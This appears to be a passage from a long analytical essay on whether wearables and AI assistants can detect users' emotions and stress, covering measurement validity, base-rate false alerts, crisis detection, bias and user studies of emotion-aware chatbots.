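Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations. The watch measures arousal, which also rises when people are enjoying themselves. Bodily strain and the feeling of stress may also be different things, though both are called stress. They cite another study that used the same model of watch, in which stress scores rose after vaccination even in people who reported no side effects. The watch may have correctly detected strain on those people's bodies, but the scores were not evidence that they were upset.

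Both the watch's scores and the students' ratings may also be poor measures of stress. Garmin's algorithm is secret, and an unusual number of scores sit at exactly 25, the top of the range that the watch labels as rest. Siepe and colleagues speculate that this may keep the watch from reporting stress too often. The students answered a single question about stress, and their average rating was only 2.43 out of 7. The study had excluded people with moderate or severe depression and several other mental health problems. A group with more severe stress might show a stronger relationship between scores and ratings, although students with more depressive symptoms at the start did not.

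Other studies of Garmin's score suggest the same thing. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* describes one in which the score was associated with positive moods of moderate or high intensity, but not with agitated negative ones. It also covers *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, in which Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues found that heart rate alone predicted reported stress better than the stress score did. If that finding holds, the calculation that turns heart rate into "stress" may lose some useful information.

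Sensors can still provide some information about feelings. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* describes models that combined phone and watch data from 245 people with depression. For 11 of 15 questions about mood, motivation and pleasure, the models did better than chance at predicting the answers of people who were not in the training data. Beating chance is a low standard for an assistant that might change what it writes based on such predictions. But phones also record behaviour, and combining behaviour with bodily signals may be more useful than measuring pulse alone.

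The ring's sleep figure is the best evidence in the resignation case, but its link to reported sleep quality is modest. In the Leiden data, one extra point of reported sleep quality went with about 20 more minutes of sleep, and a person can sleep long but badly.

### Felt emotion and annotators' labels

Siepe and colleagues compared the watch's readings with felt emotion, which is what people report feeling. Many tests of emotion recognition instead use perceived emotion, which is what observers judge someone to feel. The two often differ, so a system can predict one very well and the other poorly.

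The use of observers' labels goes back to psychology experiments from the 1960s. Alexander Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* describes how Paul Ekman and colleagues started with 3,000 posed photographs and chose those that seemed to them to show a single emotion. They then asked people in several countries to match each photograph to one of six words. This task suited machine learning well because it already had a picture as the input and a word as the correct answer. By 1992, Ekman was meeting computer scientists to discuss automating facial analysis, because a trained person needed about an hour to code a minute of video.

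People agree more about what a face shows when they have to choose from a fixed list of words. Barrett notes that 95% of the studies in one major analysis of emotion recognition used such lists. Participants from Western countries picked the expected answer about 85% of the time, and those from cultures less similar to the United States about 72%. When people could answer more freely, they might read the same scowl as sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone, most of which a list of six emotions would leave out.

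Modern datasets have a similar weakness. Mattioli and Cabitza (2024), in *Not in My Face*, explain that developers of facial emotion recognition usually ask human raters to label pictures and then treat those labels as the truth, although raters often disagree. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes a related problem in studies that look for emotions in brain and body data. Scientists choose the categories in advance and pick films or music that separate them as clearly as possible, so a successful classifier may be detecting differences between the films or music rather than between emotions.

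Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 clips of people talking, and the annotators' labels match what the speakers felt in 600 of them. A model that reproduced every label would score 100% despite being wrong about 400 speakers' feelings, while a model that correctly identified what all 1,000 speakers felt would score only 60%.

Current multimodal models can take in voice and video as well as text. Even a more capable model may not detect what people feel, because training it on annotators' labels makes it better at predicting those labels. To test whether it detects felt emotion, researchers would need to ask the speakers how they felt, ideally straight after the recording, and keep those answers out of the model's input. They would also need recordings of ordinary conversation, because actors' recordings are labelled with the emotion they were told to portray, which they may not have felt.

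Text has a further complication because people sometimes say how they feel. A model needs to do little more than understand the words to label "I'm exhausted and I can't face Monday" as distress. A bare request for a resignation email is harder to judge. Annotators might see anger in a curt message from someone who has a better job lined up and is being brief because they want to go to bed. If a benchmark mixes the two kinds of message, a model can score well by getting the easy ones right, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it infers the feelings of users who haven't mentioned them.

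### What the theories of emotion imply

Disagreements about this evidence partly reflect different ideas of what an emotion is. According to basic-emotion theories, which Ekman did most to popularise, people have a small set of evolved emotions, each with a characteristic pattern in the face and body. Variation around the pattern comes from other sources, such as social rules about when to show anger, or attempts to hide it. If this is right, sensing emotions is mainly an engineering problem that better sensors and more data should eventually solve. Some supporters argue that laboratory films are too weak to provoke the full response, so the patterns might appear only in real life. The smartwatch study does not refute these theories, since stress isn't one of the basic emotions and the students were seldom very stressed.

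Appraisal theories focus on how a person evaluates an event, such as whether it is unexpected or obstructs a goal. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out a version in which specific evaluations directly produce specific parts of an expression. Observers then infer the evaluations first and the emotion second. An assistant built on this theory might infer from a furrowed brow that something is in the user's way, rather than immediately concluding that the user is angry. It would then need to know whether the obstacle was the user's manager or a sentence the user was struggling to write.

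In constructionist theories, such as Barrett's, anger is a category that people use to group very different episodes, with no hidden pattern common to them all. The body does whatever each episode requires, and shouting in anger places different demands on the heart than sitting in silent anger. If so, no sensor could detect anger in general. A system might still learn what one person's signals tend to mean in familiar situations, but it would need a lot of context, which might provide most of the information. In the resignation case, the request is probably better evidence of the user's state of mind than the pulse.

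The theories are hard to test against each other. Siegel and colleagues complain that researchers have dismissed repeated failures to find fingerprints as noise, which makes the classical view difficult to disprove. The constructionist view is also difficult to disprove, because almost any amount of variation fits it. A bodily pattern that identified the same emotion in study after study would count against it, but researchers have not yet produced one. Until they do, a company that sells an anger detector is relying on the theory with weaker evidence, while a company that sells an arousal detector depends much less on theory.

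### Is self-report a fair standard?

When a watch's reading disagrees with what its wearer reports feeling, the report might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues note that people have to put their feelings into words, that they can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and that some people have great difficulty describing emotions (a condition called alexithymia). A single question on a phone also captures less than a careful interview.

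However, there is no better measure than self-report. Brain scans and bodily signals don't identify emotions consistently from one study to the next, and scientists who look for such signals usually rely on participants' reports, or on their own assumptions, to decide which emotion was present. Adolphs and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on whether conscious experience is central to emotion. Someone who thinks it isn't could accept that a person can be afraid without feeling afraid, and would have less reason to defer to self-report.

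Whether self-report is a fair standard therefore depends on what a system claims to detect. If a ring reports bodily strain, the right check is a medical measurement, because a user can feel fine without the ring being wrong. If an assistant tells the same user that they seem upset, the claim is about how they feel, and their own answer is the best evidence available. The user may be mistaken or may not want to say, but a pulse reading and four hours of sleep data give the assistant very little basis for overruling them.

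## What follows when a reading is wrong?

Suppose a stress detector were better than any described so far. It sends an alert 80% of the time when a user is stressed (its sensitivity) and sends nothing 80% of the time when the user isn't (its specificity). If users are stressed in only one check out of ten, most of its alerts will still be wrong. Whether an assistant should act on them depends on how accurate the detector is, how common stress is, and how much harm mistakes do.

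### Why most alerts can be wrong

In 100 checks, the user would be stressed in 10 and not stressed in 90. The detector's results would look like this:

| | User stressed | User not stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 18 |
| No alert | 2 | 72 |

Of the 26 alerts, 8 are correct, so the detector's positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) is 31%. False alerts outnumber true ones because there are nine times as many opportunities for them. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that never sent an alert would be right in 90 checks out of 100, while the detector is right in 80.

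An alert still raises the probability of stress from 10% to 31%, but frequent checks produce many false alerts. EmBot, the app that starts a conversation when it detects stress, makes about 50 checks a day. At that rate, this detector would produce about 4 correct alerts and 9 false ones every day. Real detectors may well be worse. EmLLM's classifier was close to chance on the students who tried it, and an alert from a classifier no better than chance would leave the probability of stress at 10%.

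Other evidence also changes how likely an alert is to be correct. Suppose that 40% of people who ask for a resignation email late at night are stressed (a made-up figure). In 100 such cases, the same detector would send 32 correct alerts and 12 false ones, so 73% of its alerts would be correct. Much of that increase comes from the request itself, which the assistant can read without a sensor.

### How sure is sure enough?

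An assistant should act on an alert if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. Call the probability that the user is stressed p, the benefit of a correct response B and the cost of a false one C, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a gentler tone does 3 units of good when the user is stressed and 1 unit of harm when they aren't, the assistant should use it when the chance of stress is above 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. An alert that is right 31% of the time is reliable enough. If the assistant calls a relative instead, a false alarm might do 6 units of harm, because it embarrasses the user and reveals something private. With the benefit still at 3, the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 9, or 67%, and the same alert is far too unreliable.

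These numbers are only illustrative, and the rule gives no source for real ones, which also differ between users. Someone who wants a curt email may find a gentle one worse than no help at all, and if the assistant softens the email, the manager will read the result of the mistake.

The rule also treats each alert separately, although the tenth false alert of the day probably does more harm than the first, because people stop paying attention. The mental health experts whom Dongre and colleagues interviewed worried about this, and suggested capping the number of alerts and having the app detect when users were losing interest.

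In the resignation case, the assistant could write the email as asked and add one line offering to schedule it for the morning. A calm user would lose a few seconds, so weak evidence could justify the offer. Refusing to write the email until morning would need much stronger evidence.

### Detecting people at risk of suicide

A correct response can do far more good in a crisis, which justifies acting on weaker evidence. But crises are rare, so a much larger share of alerts is false.

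OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people a week, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The estimate is based on what people write, so it includes some who are not in danger and misses people who are in danger but don't write about it.

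Out of a million users, 1,500 would have such conversations. A detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,485 of them, but it would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only 13% of its alerts would be correct. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the same detector checked single messages, only about 5% of its alerts would be correct at that rate.

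At 13%, acting is worthwhile if a correct response does about seven times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. Showing a helpline number easily meets that test, since most people who don't need it can ignore it. Contacting a parent or the police is harder to justify.

OpenAI's current practice is roughly to require more checks before more intrusive responses. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had begun routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which OpenAI said apply safety guidelines more consistently. If the detector is wrong, the user gets a different model and perhaps a slower answer. ChatGPT also directs people to crisis helplines.

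Notifying another person takes more steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a contact, who has to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, the user first sees a warning that ChatGPT may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour, before any notice goes out. The contact learns that self-harm came up but receives no chat details, and OpenAI concedes that the notice may not always reflect what the user is going through.

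Human review can remove many false alerts. Suppose the reviewers pass on 90% of the correct alerts in the example and reject 90% of the false ones. They would send about 1,337 correct notices and 999 false ones, so 57% would be correct, compared with 13% without review. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is optimistic because both rely on the same words. Experts also disagree about such conversations, and clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

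For teenagers with linked accounts, OpenAI contacts parents after a similar review, unless the parents have opted out. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that the company accepts occasional false alarms because it would rather alert parents than stay silent. The system can also fail to send alerts that it should, and Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* points out that nobody outside the company knows how often this happens. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report of such failures.

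OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes many of the cases in which ChatGPT failed to block harmful content to a classifier that underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI responded by adjusting the thresholds. Lower thresholds catch more people, but they produce more and more false alerts for each extra person found. Suppose that a higher threshold has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and a lower one has 99% for both. Per million users, the lower threshold finds 135 more people and wrongly flags almost 9,000 more, or about 67 false alerts for each extra person found. That ratio may be acceptable when the response is a helpline message, but not when it is a message to the user's parents.

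Another approach is to give the model more context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next. In internal tests with its default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and a mistaken note could affect several later conversations. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't make everyday replies worse, but it doesn't measure how often they lead to false alarms.

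All these systems rely on what people write. Bodily signals alone would be much worse at detecting crises. Even if a raised pulse were twice as common among people planning suicide as among everyone else, the probability that someone with a raised pulse was planning suicide would be only 0.3%, up from 0.15% without that information.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after telling ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, parents or best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought her job search explained it. A sleep-tracking ring might have recorded the bad sleep, but that already had an ordinary explanation, and only what she told the chatbot revealed the danger.

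### Do people believe the device?

A wrong reading does less harm if the user recognises it as wrong, but some people instead change their minds about how they feel. Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, tested this by presenting skin-conductance data to 64 participants in three ways. One version of the system described the data as showing that the person was "alert and engaged", another described it as showing that they were "stressed", and a third gave no interpretation. The description significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. Some overrode their own judgement because they thought the system had privileged information about their feelings.

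Skin conductance mainly reflects arousal, so either description could fit the same reading. A designer who chooses the word "stressed" may influence the user's feelings with a label the reading doesn't support. In a separate survey, Hollis and colleagues found that many of the 188 respondents expected such systems to measure their emotions objectively.

*The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) suggests more resistance. Sixteen people wore a Fitbit for three weeks, and in interviews 14 described ignoring readings that contradicted their feelings. One said that a watch wasn't going to tell them they had slept well. But another had been satisfied with a night's sleep until a poor score left them "a bit demotivated for the day". The same person had once felt stressed, seen a normal heart rate and calmed down, so trusting a reading over one's own feelings can be pleasant as well as harmful.

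The two studies can be reconciled. People may overestimate their independence, and participants in the experiment deferred to the system even though they reported ways of testing it. The interviewees were also unusual in that most came from a university and all but one had used a similar device before. An assistant may also be more persuasive than a watch because it can explain its reading and respond to doubts. Dongre and colleagues' experts warned that users might give a chatbot more authority if a wearable's detection had prompted it to speak.

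Users' deference can also make a wrong reading seem right. If the assistant tells a calm user that they seem stressed, and the user comes to agree, the system records the reading as correct. A company that trains its next detector on those answers would be training it to reproduce the first one's errors.

### Who gets the wrong readings?

An average error rate can hide large differences between users. One participant in *The Data-Expectation Gap* had an above-average resting heart rate and believed that a Garmin watch recorded it as stress. The study also analysed online reviews, including one from a wheelchair user whose watch counted steps. In another review, a watch recorded water breaks as falls and made unnecessary calls to the wearer's husband or to 911.

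Race affects readings of the face. Mattioli and Cabitza cite an analysis of photographs of professional basketball players in which software from Face++ and Microsoft tended to assign more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. One likely cause is that people more readily see aggression in an ambiguous expression on a Black face, and a system that learns from their labels can learn the same bias. Culture also matters. In the studies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, Western observers picked the expected emotion about 13 percentage points more often than other observers did. That gap is between human observers, but many systems learn from such judgements.

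Researchers seem to have measured much less about disability, neurotype and medication, though these could plausibly cause errors too. Beta blockers slow the heart and could hide a response the detector relies on, and stimulants can raise the pulse of someone who feels fine. An autistic user may speak in a flat tone that a classifier trained on other people's voices labels as sadness. Heart-rate variability also falls with age, so a detector with one cut-off for everyone would flag older people too often.

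Even a moderate gap in error rates between groups can change what the assistant should do. Suppose the stress detector wrongly flags 40% of calm moments for one group of users, instead of 20%. In 100 checks, that group gets 8 correct alerts and 36 false ones, so only 18% are correct, which is below the 25% threshold for a gentler tone. If the group makes up a tenth of all users, 29% of alerts across all users are still correct, and a company that looks only at the overall figure would conclude that the feature helps. To find the problem, it would have to measure errors separately for each group, which may require sensitive data about race, health or disability.

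### Baselines, questions and the user's own account

Comparing each reading with the user's personal baseline removes some of these errors. People who have a naturally fast pulse, or who have taken the same medication for years, would no longer seem permanently stressed. But a new prescription or a cold can still move a reading away from the baseline. A system that flagged every drop in variability as large as the one in the resignation case would also produce about 24 alerts a year by chance alone.

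Baselines also make lasting problems harder to detect. If a user has been miserable since before they bought the ring, the system will treat misery as normal for them.

Another remedy is to ask the user, as EmBot does. Asking does less harm than a mistaken intervention, so weaker evidence can justify it. But at 31% precision, more than two-thirds of the questions would go to people who aren't stressed, and the stressed people the detector misses wouldn't be asked.

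The wording matters because of the deference that Hollis and colleagues found. Unlike "How are you feeling about this?", "You seem stressed, is that right?" suggests an answer. Mentioning a raised heart rate, as some of Dongre and colleagues' experts wanted, is more transparent but also leads the user towards a particular answer. An assistant could ask the neutral question first and mention the reading afterwards, so that the reading doesn't influence the user's first answer.

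The assistant should then give the user's answer priority over the reading. If the user says that they are calm and have a better job lined up, it should discard the inference and write the email, without looking for signs that they are wrong. This works well for everyday feelings, which the user usually knows best. It is less safe in a crisis, because people at risk may deny it. Even then, the best reason to doubt a denial is something else the person has said, not their pulse. If someone writes that they plan to kill themselves, the assistant should take it just as seriously when a ring reads them as calm.

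### Declining to predict

A system can also withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) tested this approach in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* on a related task, predicting whether a speaker's emotion is about to change.

To decide when it may commit, Wen and colleagues calculate a minimum confidence from a set of past conversations. For each possible cut-off, they find the share of the system's predictions that were wrong in each conversation, and count a conversation with no predictions as zero error. Raising the cut-off can remove a correct prediction before a wrong one, so they use the worst error rate at that cut-off or any stricter one. They then average over the n conversations and choose the lowest cut-off that satisfies:

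(n × average error + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 is a margin for the limited number of conversations seen. With 99 conversations and a target of 10%, for example, the average error can be at most 9.1%. If new conversations are drawn from the same mix as the old ones, the expected error in a new one will then be no higher than the target.

Wen and colleagues found that the method met its error targets, which ranged from 10% to 30%, in all 12 configurations when results were averaged over 20 repeated tests. But the guarantee covers the average error across all conversations, including those in which the system makes no prediction. Suppose the system makes predictions in 14 of 100 conversations and 55% of those predictions are wrong. The average error over all 100 conversations is 7.7%, which is below a 10% target, but a user who receives a prediction is more likely to get a wrong one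 than a right one.

The results were very similar on MELD, a dataset of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. With one of the two models, average error was between 8% and 14% overall, but between 51% and 57% in conversations where the system made at least one prediction. Wen and colleagues say users should expect this higher error when the system makes a prediction. The comparable error was much lower on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday written conversations, at between 14% and 28%.

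The guarantee applies to the average conversation, so a system can meet it while making far more mistakes for a minority of users. It may not hold for users unlike the people in the original conversations. It also covers only agreement with the datasets' emotion labels, which may differ from what a speaker felt.

Staying silent also means missing most emotional changes. Wen and colleagues ran a separate test that limited the share of alarms that could be wrong. With a 10% limit, the share of emotional changes one model caught fell from 66% to 6% on DailyDialog and from 53% to under 2% on MELD. This may be acceptable if the assistant only uses predictions to adjust its tone, because the user still gets the email without a prediction. But a crisis detector that missed 94% of people at risk would be nearly useless.

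Designers also can't simply rely on a language model's stated confidence. Wen and colleagues asked two small open models to state their confidence, then dropped the least confident predictions. For the smaller model, the remaining predictions were better in all six comparisons. For the larger one, they were worse in all six, even after the researchers adjusted its confidence scores to match its error rate more closely. Newer models may do better, but a company would need to run the same test before using a model's stated confidence to decide when its assistant comments on a user's feelings.

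## Does sensing help users more than asking them?

An assistant could avoid many of these errors by asking users how they are, so sensing is only worth its risks if it helps people in ways that a question can't. Its supporters have some good reasons to think it might. Everyday stress builds up gradually, so people don't always notice it, and Shimgekar and colleagues cite research suggesting that people have limited insight into their own bodily signals. Those who do notice may struggle to describe the feeling or, as The Next Web points out, to start the conversation with a chatbot.

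In an example similar to the resignation case, Shimgekar and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't detect that its user slept only four hours unless the user notices and mentions it. But the chatbot could ask how the user slept.

An assistant that senses users' states should therefore be compared with one that has the same language model, memory and readiness to ask questions, but no sensor readings. Comparing it with an assistant that relies on whatever users volunteer is too easy a test. Few studies come close to the stricter test. Most change several things at once, and some have no comparison group.

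### Four weeks with MEM-STRESS

The best evidence for a case like the resignation email comes from MEM-STRESS, the chatbot that turns Oura ring data into plain statements. It has three layers of memory. Episodic memory stores all the ring's measurements, but the language model never reads them directly. Pattern memory holds the plain statements, which compare the day before each conversation with the average of all the user's earlier days. For semantic memory, a language model combines those statements with a summary of earlier chats and writes a cautious interpretation of how the user has been doing, without claiming to know why. The chatbot is instructed to prioritize the user's own account over conflicting data.

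For four weeks, 30 adults from a university community used MEM-STRESS and another 30 used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations but received no ring data. Every two days, participants wrote about a recent stressful situation, then rated their feelings before and after chatting. They completed 772 sessions. Both chatbots ran on the same model and recommended exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches practical skills for coping with distress. The researchers measured stress with a standard questionnaire about how unpredictable, uncontrollable and overloaded people have found their lives.

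| | With ring data | Without ring data |
|---|---|---|
| Average stress at the start (0 to 40) | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| Average stress after 12 sessions | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Rise in pleasant feeling during a session (scale of 1 to 9) | about 0.5 | about 0.8 |
| Praised the chatbot's tailored replies | 44.4% | 14.3% |
| Agreed that it understood their situation accurately | 62.1% | 39.3% |
| Found its suggestions generic or repetitive | 63.0% | 57.1% |

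Stress fell further in the ring group, by about 2.3 points over 12 sessions in Shimgekar and colleagues' statistical model. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.8-point larger decline to a 0.1-point smaller one, so the difference was not statistically significant. Mood improved similarly in both groups' sessions. The only significant difference in the table was in praise for tailored replies.

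With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. A difference had to be fairly large, about 0.74 standard deviations or 3.5 points on the stress scale, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The 2.3 points could also have appeared without any benefit. People who score high on a questionnaire partly because they are having a bad week tend to score lower next time, whatever happens in between. This regression to the mean could have affected the ring group more, because it started 1.5 points higher. Its decline was most visible among women and people with master's degrees, the two subgroups in which the ring group had started significantly higher, and both ended near the comparison group. The researchers also didn't assign people to groups at random. Assignment depended partly on which of two flyers people had answered, one of which advertised the chance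 to try a smart ring.

The comparison chatbot was also rather weak. It opened every conversation with a fixed template that repeated what the user had just written, and it worked from a shorter summary of earlier chats. It recalled an earlier event in only 0.5% of sessions. One of its users wanted it to look for patterns of stress in past conversations, which a chatbot can do without data from a ring. The ring group may therefore have been enthusiastic partly because their chatbot opened with something specific.

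Both groups also described a stressful situation and rated their feelings before every chat, so the study tested whether ring data add anything to asking. It can't show whether ring data could replace asking.

Some participants learned something from the data. One said the ring had helped them realise that they could be stressed without noticing, as supporters of sensing would predict. The data also made the chatbot feel more personal, but participants rated the two chatbots' recommendations about equally. The ring group wrote less, and Shimgekar and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's memory may have replaced some of the participants' own reflection.

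Almost half of the ring group (48.1%) reported problems with the sensor or tracking, such as the ring logging runs as swimming. One participant slept well and got a high sleep score, but the chatbot described their sleep as bad. When another blamed themselves for a few unproductive days, the chatbot replied that their body was showing signs of stress, but the participant explained that they had spent the energy on a trip with their partner. That mistake did little harm because the participant could correct it, which is why Shimgekar and colleagues recommend presenting readings as questions.

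### Emotion-aware assistants without sensors

A study can test an "emotion-aware" assistant without sensing anyone's emotions. To evaluate UbiMyTherapist, the Ottawa prototype, Al Ghoul had 24 people each role-play one of three fictional users: a student worried about exams, someone grieving for a friend, or someone with borderline personality disorder. Each participant talked to four versions of the chatbot. The full version had access to 30 days of emotional records, which were simulated to fit the story because a role-player's pulse would not reflect the fictional user's emotions.

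Participants rated each version from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including empathy. Three psychotherapists and two counsellors separately rated the conversations of three participants.

| Version | Participants' rating for empathy | Experts' overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.63 | 2.68 |
| With instructions to act as a therapist | 3.38 | 3.82 |
| With instructions and a therapy textbook | 4.04 | 3.66 |
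| With instructions, textbook, personal history and emotional records | 4.58 | 4.02 |

The full version scored best, but the largest improvement came from the instructions, which need no data about the user. The experts rated the full version only 0.2 points above the version with instructions alone. The last step added a personal history as well as the emotional records, so the history could account for the whole gain. Knowing that a user has just lost a close friend is probably more useful to a chatbot than a week of high stress readings.

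The order of the conversations may have mattered too. GPT-4o alone came third in all three orders Al Ghoul used, and the full version came last in two of them. The full version also asked for a username, so participants could tell it was personalised. Since they were acting, they could judge whether a reply seemed caring but not whether it would have helped them.

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-day test of how well a companion, also called PAIR, could estimate users' feelings from words alone. In 1,093 sessions, 19 users typed or spoke about something that had happened to them. The system transcribed speech and ignored tone of voice. A language model then inferred how the person had probably interpreted the event and estimated their feelings, while the user rated the same feelings without seeing the estimates.

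PAIR's estimates of valence had a correlation of 0.68 with users' own ratings, and were off by 1.2 points on average on a nine-point scale. A simpler prompt to the same model reached 0.64, so an ordinary assistant might do almost as well. The association between Garmin's stress score and students' reported stress was 0.026. That figure isn't directly comparable with PAIR's, because PAIR's users had just described an event and had already given an interview about themselves, although getting this kind of information is also the advantage of asking.

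PAIR did much worse on arousal, with a correlation of only 0.24. Some users felt it had identified the right emotion but the wrong strength, and one described its reading of hers as "way too extreme". This is a better argument for sensing, because skin conductance and pupil width reflect arousal better than valence. A sensor might supply what the text lacks, although Quan and colleagues didn't test one. Users also found a simpler remedy in stating how strongly they felt.

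Users who struggle to describe a feeling don't always need a sensor. One participant valued PAIR because it used her account of an event to identify what was behind an emotion she couldn't name.

How understood users felt had little to do with how accurate PAIR's estimates were. They felt understood when PAIR asked follow-up questions and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. This weakens the evidence from MEM-STRESS, because people may praise an assistant for understanding them even when its data aren't informative.

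It is hard to tell whether PAIR helped. Users' ratings of how pleasant they felt rose by about half a point after a session, and by 1.3 points when they had started low. But there was no comparison group, and low moods often lift by themselves. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a longer paper by Quan and colleagues on the same deployment, cites an analysis of 32 randomised trials in which AI support reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less. An assistant that only asks may therefore help for a while, and sensing would have to improve on that.

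*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026) describes another, larger companion study, with 96 people aged 18 to 26 over 21 days. The companion combined users' long-term behaviour with their emotional expressions in the moment. The researchers call their causal claims tentative, so the study can't establish whether the emotional modelling helped.

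### A tool that reads its user's face

Zhang, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, sensed their participants' emotions and included a version of their tool without sensing. The tool is meant for clinicians and explains predictions about whether a cannabis user is intoxicated. It estimates the clinician's valence and arousal from a webcam and analyses the emotional tone of what they type. When it detects stress or uncertainty, it explains the prediction step by step in a supportive tone. Otherwise it gives a shorter summary.

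Thirty-three people, only four of them clinicians, tried this version and a basic one, in an order that varied between participants. They rated the emotion-adaptive version higher on all 20 questions. For example, its explanations scored 8.09 out of 10 for clarity, compared with 6.39 for the basic version. The higher ratings may not be due to sensing, because the two versions also used different language models. The researchers had trained the adaptive version's model on examples of motivational interviewing, a supportive style of counselling, while the basic version used standard GPT-4.

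Some results suggest the training mattered more than the sensing. Self-reported stress fell by almost the same amount with both versions, 0.84 points with the adaptive one and 0.76 with the basic one. Most participants reported neutral emotions with both, so the system seldom had much emotion to adapt to. Participants also rated the adaptive version higher for response time, even though it had more processing to do, so they may have scored it higher on everything because they preferred it overall.

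Adapting to emotion also made some replies so supportive that they no longer addressed the clinical question directly. Someone who wants a resignation email might likewise get a reply that is too focused on support to address the request directly.

### Choosing the moment to offer help

An assistant that waits for questions can't help people who never ask any, but a sensor might identify good moments to offer help. In *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems*, Howe, Morshed and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with 86 workers over four weeks. Some workers scheduled short stress-reduction exercises for themselves, while others received a prompt when a system estimated that they were stressed. The prompted workers completed significantly more exercises, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much their stress fell, either after the exercises or over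 the whole study.

The prompts also depended only partly on sensing. Suh, Howe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction* that the system calculated a stress score from five inputs. Two came from the face or body: facial expressions and heart rate. The other three were emails received, meetings that day and how much of the day had passed. To decide when to send a prompt, the system combined this score with workers' own stress ratings, which it requested five times a day. Testing whether sensing improved the timing would have required another group that received just as many prompts at random times.

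Suh and colleagues analysed 1,585 prompts sent to 43 workers. Workers were less likely to respond on days with more meetings, and an assistant could get the number of meetings from a calendar. When workers had postponed an exercise to a time they chose, their odds of doing it were 77% higher, though this may be because they postponed the exercises they meant to do. Still, Howe and colleagues' participants wanted some control over the timing, so an assistant that asks "now or later?" may get much of the benefit.

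Howe and colleagues also found that participants rated low-effort exercises highest, while higher-effort exercises reduced stress the most. This is a reason to be cautious about all the studies in which sensing improved people's ratings of an assistant, since people may not give the highest ratings to what helps them most.

Dongre and colleagues interviewed 15 mental health experts about EmBot and found them interested in unprompted help but wary of it. One liked the idea of a chatbot that reaches out when a wearable detects stress. Others worried that continuous sensing would feel intrusive if it led to frequent prompts, and that badly timed prompts would put people off. They also warned that false detections could do more harm when a chatbot builds a conversation on them, and that users might rely on the system too much. No wording easily avoids these problems, because a definite interpretation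 can misrepresent ambiguous data and a very cautious one may be useless.

The experts nevertheless wanted the chatbot to ask more. One suggested that it ask whether anything had happened, such as an argument, before offering help. In that design, the sensor only determines when the chatbot checks in, and the user supplies the explanation. Some of the experts whom Al Ghoul consulted thought wearable data could help clients identify what triggers their stress between therapy sessions, but others feared that clients would feel measured, or that noisy readings would distract from what clients wanted to discuss.

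### Tutors, drivers and autistic children

Education offers some of the better evidence that adapting to emotion can help, because researchers can measure learning as well as satisfaction. AutoTutor teaches subjects such as Newtonian physics through conversation. *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* explains that the original version adapts to what students seem to understand. D'Mello, Lehman and Sullins compared a version without emotion sensing with one that also detected boredom, confusion and frustration from the conversation, body movements and facial features. The emotion-sensitive version improved learning, especially deeper understanding, among students who knew little about the subject.

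This experiment compared tutors with and without emotion sensing, but only the emotion-sensitive tutor expressed emotion through an on-screen character's face and voice. Those expressions may have encouraged students regardless of what the sensors detected.

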